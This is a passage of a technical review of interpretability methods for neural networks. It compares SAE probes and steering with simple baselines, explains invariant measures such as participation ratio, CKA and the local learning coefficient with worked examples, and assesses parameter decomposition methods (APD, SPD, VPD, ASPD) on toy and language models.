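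The paper cites Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps, as evidence that such predictions are possible. Finding the relevant variables helped them predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as deciding whether a price lies between two limits when the currency changes from dollars to Turkish lira. This is close to level 6, because the predictions concern cases outside those used to find the variables. The reply doesn't imply that linear maps are correct in general, and it includes the concession that the right restriction may differ between kinds of network and between tasks, and that some networks encode information in more complex shapes.

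### Usefulness as the standard

One response is to judge a dictionary by whether it helps with a task, rather than by whether it contains the network's own features. Joshi and colleagues describe a recent shift towards this "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers try to improve measurable results and put less weight on explaining the model's internals. A method then has to beat simpler alternatives at something that matters to its users. This standard avoids much of the circularity, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly and still do worse than a simple baseline. In the comparisons of SAE probes with ordinary probes, for example, the SAE probes rarely did better.

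Steering has produced similar results. Lamsiyah and colleagues report on CLaS-Bench, a test of control over the language in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers. Its score combines use of the right language with relevance to the question. A simple method, which subtracts the average activation for other languages from the average for the desired one and steers along the difference, scored 84.5. A version that computes the difference in SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone, but it is a clear reason to start with the simple method when controlling language.

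A commenter on the outside review ran a test of this kind on the J-lens, using a public version to detect when a model was silently following a hint. The J-lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that only counted words. The lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The reviewer had already recommended the J-lens mainly for suggesting explanations that other methods can check, and a detection score does not measure that use.

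Usefulness depends on the task, so it doesn't give a single ranking of dictionaries or features. For example, removing information about a text's language from its vector can improve search across several languages, while strengthening that information helps a model answer in the right language.

The main objection is that a useful direction need not be one of the network's own units. In the three-coordinate example, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 controls the output very well, although the network never uses it. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a feature can remain useful for control after its mechanistic explanation has failed. Conversely, removing a real feature from one route may have no effect if the network carries the same information along another.

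For someone who only wants control, this may not matter until conditions change. Joshi and colleagues point out that methods that work locally often fail elsewhere, citing circuits whose effect on behaviour is brittle when the inputs change. Suppose all the positive reviews in a test set are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants. A direction that mixes sentiment with topic would control sentiment well on that set but could fail on a negative film review. No experiment on the original reviews could separate sentiment from topic, whether it measured correlations or edited activations.

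A practical test can include such cases by varying the topic, the wording or the names. For claims about control, Lamsiyah and colleagues also ask for comparisons with equally well-tuned baselines, and for measurements of side effects and of how long the effect lasts. For claims about mechanism, they ask for checks on reconstruction error and on alternative pathways through the network. A company that wants its model to answer in French can reasonably skip the checks on mechanism, which a researcher would also need to support a claim to have found how the model chooses French.

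## Measures that need no feature list

Researchers can also measure properties of a network without naming any features, such as how widely a layer's activations spread, how similar two layers are, or how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. In the French-and-dog layer, the two-feature and three-feature lists describe the same activations, so a measure computed from the activations alone has the same value under both. Researchers can therefore compute it without choosing between the lists, but it gives them no evidence about which to choose.

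### Dimensions that carry variance

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a layer's activations spread over. The researcher runs the network on a set of inputs and finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. If λ_i is the variance along direction i,

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is n. Rotating the activations, shifting them or multiplying them all by the same number does not change the result. This makes the measure a useful check on an SAE's feature count, which can change when the activations double in size.

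Suppose a layer stores two independent features, each with variance 1, along perpendicular unit vectors. The participation ratio is (1 + 1)²/(1² + 1²) = 2. Now suppose a layer stores three such features along unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. The variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5 along one axis and 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5 along the other, so the participation ratio is (1.5 + 1.5)²/(1.5² + 1.5²), which is again 2. The participation ratio can't reveal superposition because the third feature doesn't change it. Bereska and colleagues note that such measures count significant dimensions, not features per neuron.

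The activations may still contain evidence of the third feature. If the features are sparse, most activations lie along two lines in one layer and three in the other, but the participation ratio doesn't reflect this because it uses only variances. If every feature follows a bell curve, both layers produce round clouds of points that differ only in size, so no measure computed from the activations could show which layer has the extra feature.

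The participation ratio also depends on scale. If the layer with two features stretches one axis threefold, the variances become 9 and 1, and the ratio drops from 2 to 100/82, or about 1.22. The layer still stores the same two features, and the next layer's weights could undo the stretch. Correlation between features can also lower the ratio. If 45% of texts are in French and mention a dog, 45% do neither, 5% are only in French, and 5% only mention a dog, the French-and-dog layer has variances of 0.45 and 0.05 along its principal axes, and its participation ratio is again about 1.22. Rescaling every direction to equal variance would remove both effects, but the ratio would then always equal the number of directions with nonzero variance.

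Effective rank uses entropy instead of squares. It applies e^H, the formula Bereska and colleagues use for their SAE count, to the directions' shares of the spread. For the stretched layer, it gives 1.38 if the shares come from variances and 1.75 if they come from standard deviations, which the original definition uses. Anyone reporting effective rank should state which they used.

Both measures overestimate the dimension of curved data. If a network places the time of day around a circle, the participation ratio is 2, although one coordinate is enough to specify the time. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed locally, which here is 1. A common estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each of N points to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

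d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

In a space with many dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than its nearest, so the logarithms of the distance ratios are small and the estimate is high. Any smooth, reversible change of coordinates preserves the true intrinsic dimension, but only rotation, shifting and uniform scaling are sure to preserve the estimate, because other changes can alter the ratios.

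The dimension also depends on noise. The French-and-dog layer has only four possible activations, and a set of four points has dimension 0. Adding a little noise in every direction raises the dimension to 2. A researcher therefore has to decide which distances are large enough to matter.

Bereska and colleagues support their feature count by comparing it with studies of intrinsic dimension. In Pythia-70M, the count peaks in the early MLP layers and then declines, and they say those studies show a similar pattern. One study they cite for this, from 2019, measured image classifiers. Similar curves from different networks are weak support for a count, and computing both quantities on the same activations would be a better check.

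### Comparing layers and separating categories

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers on the same inputs. If X and Y hold the two layers' activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating either layer or scaling it uniformly leaves it unchanged.

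CKA can be higher for a pair of layers in which one has lost information than for a pair in which both have kept it. If one layer stores two independent features on perpendicular axes and another does the same but stretches one axis threefold, their CKA is 10/√164, or 0.78. If one layer stores three features on perpendicular axes and another loses information by squeezing them into a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, their CKA is 0.82.

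Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, also ignores stretching. It gives the stretched pair a perfect score, but it also gives the squeezed pair a perfect score if the researcher averages over the two dimensions that can be matched. Ignoring every reversible linear change can also make a comparison useless. With 100 inputs and two layers of 100 independent coordinates, some linear map always turns one layer's activations into the other's, whatever the layers represent.

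Similarity scores need a random baseline too. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a related score to compare the subspaces that attention heads read from and write to. They calculate that two random heads with 128 dimensions each, in a layer of 768, would score about 0.14. They also weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it, because overlap matters less where the activations vary little.

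Manifold capacity measures how many categories a layer can keep apart. The researcher groups the inputs, for example by putting all photographs of one object together, and treats each group's activations as a cloud. The researcher then assigns each cloud at random to one of two sides and checks whether a flat boundary can separate the sides. The capacity is the largest number of clouds per dimension for which such a boundary exists at least half the time. It is 2 for single points and falls as the clouds become larger or spread in more directions. Rotating the activations or scaling them uniformly does not change it.

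This measure needs the groups but not feature directions. Grouping photographs by colour instead of by object could give a different capacity for the same layer, so the researcher's list of categories takes the place of the feature list.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how flat the network's loss is around its trained weights, with a smaller coefficient meaning a flatter loss. Nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's occupy a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the coefficient. If the extra loss is w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If w₂ has no effect and the extra loss is just w₁², they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2.

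In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, the learning coefficient λ is d/2, but in neural networks it can be much smaller. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that singular learning theory measures simplicity by λ instead of by the number of parameters. The theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent, the method used to train real networks.

According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), the learning coefficient equals a quantity from algebraic geometry that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Stretching w₁ threefold changes the width of the strip, but not how the width shrinks with ε. The coefficient is therefore less sensitive to arbitrary scaling than the participation ratio is.

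The estimate of the local learning coefficient has no such protection. Researchers let the weights move randomly near their trained values, record the average rise in loss and multiply it by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) notes that this sampling introduces extra settings, such as the step size. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), step sizes ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments.

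*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) applies the estimate to toy networks that store six features in two dimensions. It treats the values as valid for ranking solutions but warns that correct values can be hard to obtain. If the step size is wrong, the weights can move to a different solution with lower loss.

*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) shows that the estimate varies with the part of the network studied. It reports 157 ± 57 for a whole model, using sampler settings that did not transfer well, and 147 ± 2 for one block. For a single inactive unit the estimate was negative, although the true coefficient cannot be.

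As a network trains, its estimated coefficient can jump when new internal structure forms. The 0.908 correlation between this coefficient and the SAE-based feature count comes from a network going through such a change. Any two quantities that change sharply at the same moment will correlate strongly, so the result is better evidence that the count detects the change than that the count is accurate.

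### What invariance costs

| Measure | What it returns | What leaves it unchanged | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, effective rank | Number of dimensions the activations spread over | Rotation, shifting, uniform scaling | Inputs, a scale for each axis |
| Intrinsic dimension | Coordinates needed locally | In theory, any smooth reversible change | Inputs, a noise level |
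| CKA | Similarity of two layers | Rotation, shifting and uniform scaling of either layer | Shared inputs, a scale for each axis |
| Manifold capacity | Separable categories per dimension | Rotation, uniform scaling | Inputs grouped into categories |
| Local learning coefficient | Flatness of the loss near the trained weights | In theory, any smooth reversible change of the weights | A loss, inputs, sampler settings |

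A 45-degree rotation makes both neurons in the French-and-dog layer polysemantic but changes none of the activation measures in the table. These measures don't depend on the choice of axes, so they can't show which axes the features lie on.

The remaining choices can substantially change the result. On all-English texts, the French neuron never varies, and the layer's participation ratio drops from 2 to 1. Most of these measures also assume an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles in activation space. The usual rule treats a unit of change along every axis as equally important, even if some changes affect the network's output more than others. For example, the high-variance direction in GPT-2 Small that barely affects the output would weigh heavily in a participation ratio.

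### Letting the weights choose the units

Parameter decomposition uses the weights to try to recover the missing information about units. One part of a network may read an activation along north-east, while another reads the same activation along east and north. A dictionary of activations has to divide the activation between these directions, but the weights could show that the network uses all three.

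Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into a sum of components. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), has three aims: the components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning it spans few layers and directions. APD estimates each component's influence on the output, keeps the k most influential and trains them to reproduce the output on their own.

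APD largely recovered the intended mechanisms in three toy settings, including features in superposition. The Apollo Research team acknowledges that this took a lot of tuning and that some components still mixed mechanisms, which it suspects happened because k was fixed.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced this step with random ablation. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form u vᵀ, which read an activation along v and write along u. A small network predicts how important each piece is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number between its g and 1, and trains the altered network to give the original output. A penalty keeps g low. The output must therefore stay the same whether a piece marked unimportant is on, off or partly on.

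Requiring the pieces to add up to the original matrix can prevent the splitting that sparsity encourages in SAEs. Suppose three features, with unit directions w_i spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, pass through a matrix that leaves every activation unchanged. If each feature had its own piece, w_i w_iᵀ, then keeping only the active feature's piece would give the right output with one piece active at a time. But all three pieces together would give an output 1.5 times the correct size, so they don't meet the requirement. Two pieces on perpendicular axes do, because they add up to the original matrix.

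In a toy network with five features in two dimensions, SPD found five pieces for the matrix that writes the features and two for an identity matrix placed after it. In the toy models of superposition, the directions SPD recovered matched the true ones almost perfectly, and their lengths were within about 3% of the true lengths. The vectors APD recovered were about 10% too short.

Another toy model shows how hard it can be to say what the correct units are. A network with 50 neurons approximates x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. APD and SPD both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per input. For the matrix leading out, APD found 100 parts, while SPD found 50 pieces that acted together as a single component. Bushnaq and his co-authors had been unsure which answer to expect, but they now prefer SPD's and attribute APD's to the choice of k.

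With a stronger penalty on importance, SPD also split the outgoing matrix into about one piece per input, but reconstruction got worse. So the number of units depended on a training setting, even in a network designed for the test. The researchers settled on the expected answer for that matrix partly by looking at the decompositions.

### From toy models to language models

The inputs matter as much as the penalty. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active pieces, some of which affected only one of the two facts. They warn that when the inputs use so little of the network, training can use the idle pieces to build a computation that the original network never performed. To discourage this, they added a loss computed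 with only some layers replaced at a time.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) decompose a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that do the most damage. It split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used overall and 205 on an average token.

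Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD makes fewer assumptions than methods that train a replacement network, because any combination of its pieces is a possible set of weights for the original network. In a comparison that supports this, they replaced all the MLP layers with transcoders trained to preserve the model's output, and gave each transcoder either the original activations or ones containing errors from earlier replacements. Transcoders trained for one condition increased the loss 3 to 20 times as much in the other. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42, although the best transcoders increased the loss less than this in the condition they were trained for.

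VPD also gives a count that does not grow with the size of the dictionary. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available varied eightfold, while the number of active transcoder latents rose roughly in line with dictionary size. This is better evidence for a count than a single SAE can provide. The number still depends on what counts as "in use". The 10,000 figure includes every piece with an average importance above one in a million, while the lower figures include only pieces active at least once per million tokens.

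A method can find about the same number of features with each seed without finding the same features. Across seeds, the closest matches between VPD's reading directions had an average cosine of 0.52, and those between its writing directions averaged 0.48, compared with about 0.13 before training. Per-layer transcoders trained to reconstruct activations reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many decompositions may be equally faithful to the same network.

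The low agreement also weakens one of the paper's tests for feature splitting. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% of the latents in a small transcoder matched against a large one. But the test also counts a piece with no match as unsplit, and VPD runs often find different pieces.

### Assumptions about simple and sparse components

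VPD still assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. In a forum thread on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant says the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were active on every token. Some pieces are active almost everywhere. For example, two that direct attention to recent tokens matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. SPD had this difficulty with the toy network's outgoing matrix, where it found 50 pieces that are always active together and whose individual directions are arbitrary.

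Measuring simplicity also requires a choice. A piece of the form u vᵀ may combine several mechanisms, even though it looks as simple as a piece can be. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 circuits, only one active at a time, where groups of eight can merge into a single such piece. Penalising the number of active pieces does not favour separating them. VPD therefore adds a penalty that rises slightly faster than a piece's frequency of use. Ignoring constant factors, a piece active on 200 tokens has a penalty of 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530, while two pieces active on 100 tokens each have a combined penalty of about 1,332. If both versions pass the ablation test, this penalty favours the split. The team says that it lacks a principled measure of simplicity and that the penalty may not be the best one.

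The pieces only partly pass the ablation test. The language model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.72 with all the pieces switched on and to 2.94 with only the important ones. An adversary searching for a harmful combination of unimportant pieces changes the output by 0.83 in KL divergence with 20 steps and by 40 with 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can exploit noise in unused circuits, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough. Shi and colleagues also cite research that questions the more basic assumption that mechanisms add up linearly in the weights.

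Later methods make different assumptions to work on ordinary pretrained models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) looks for units with few connections, and one version uses only the weights. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions. Their method, ASPD, jointly trains a sparse dictionary of activations and the pieces of a weight matrix, and each piece is on only when its matching latent is active.

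ASPD works on individual matrices from models as large as Qwen-3-8B, and on all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small. To test whether its pieces have recognisable meanings, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts that activate one piece and a fifth that activates a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. On one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% for VPD, the rate expected from guessing. On Qwen the figures were 57% and 22%. VPD did poorly on these larger models, but the team applied it to one matrix at a time, whereas the original work decomposed all the matrices of a small model together.

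ASPD achieves this partly by bringing back the feature list. Its latents determine when each piece is active, and it drops both the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights and the ablation test that limited splitting. Cao and colleagues test the pieces against a separate SAE trained on the matrix's output, rather than against ASPD's own latents. On Qwen, they removed the pieces linked to one of that SAE's latents and measured the effect on that latent relative to the others. This relative effect was 6.7 times as large as when they removed random pieces. The pieces therefore support targeted edits, but both the method and the test define a target as a sparse latent with a single direction.
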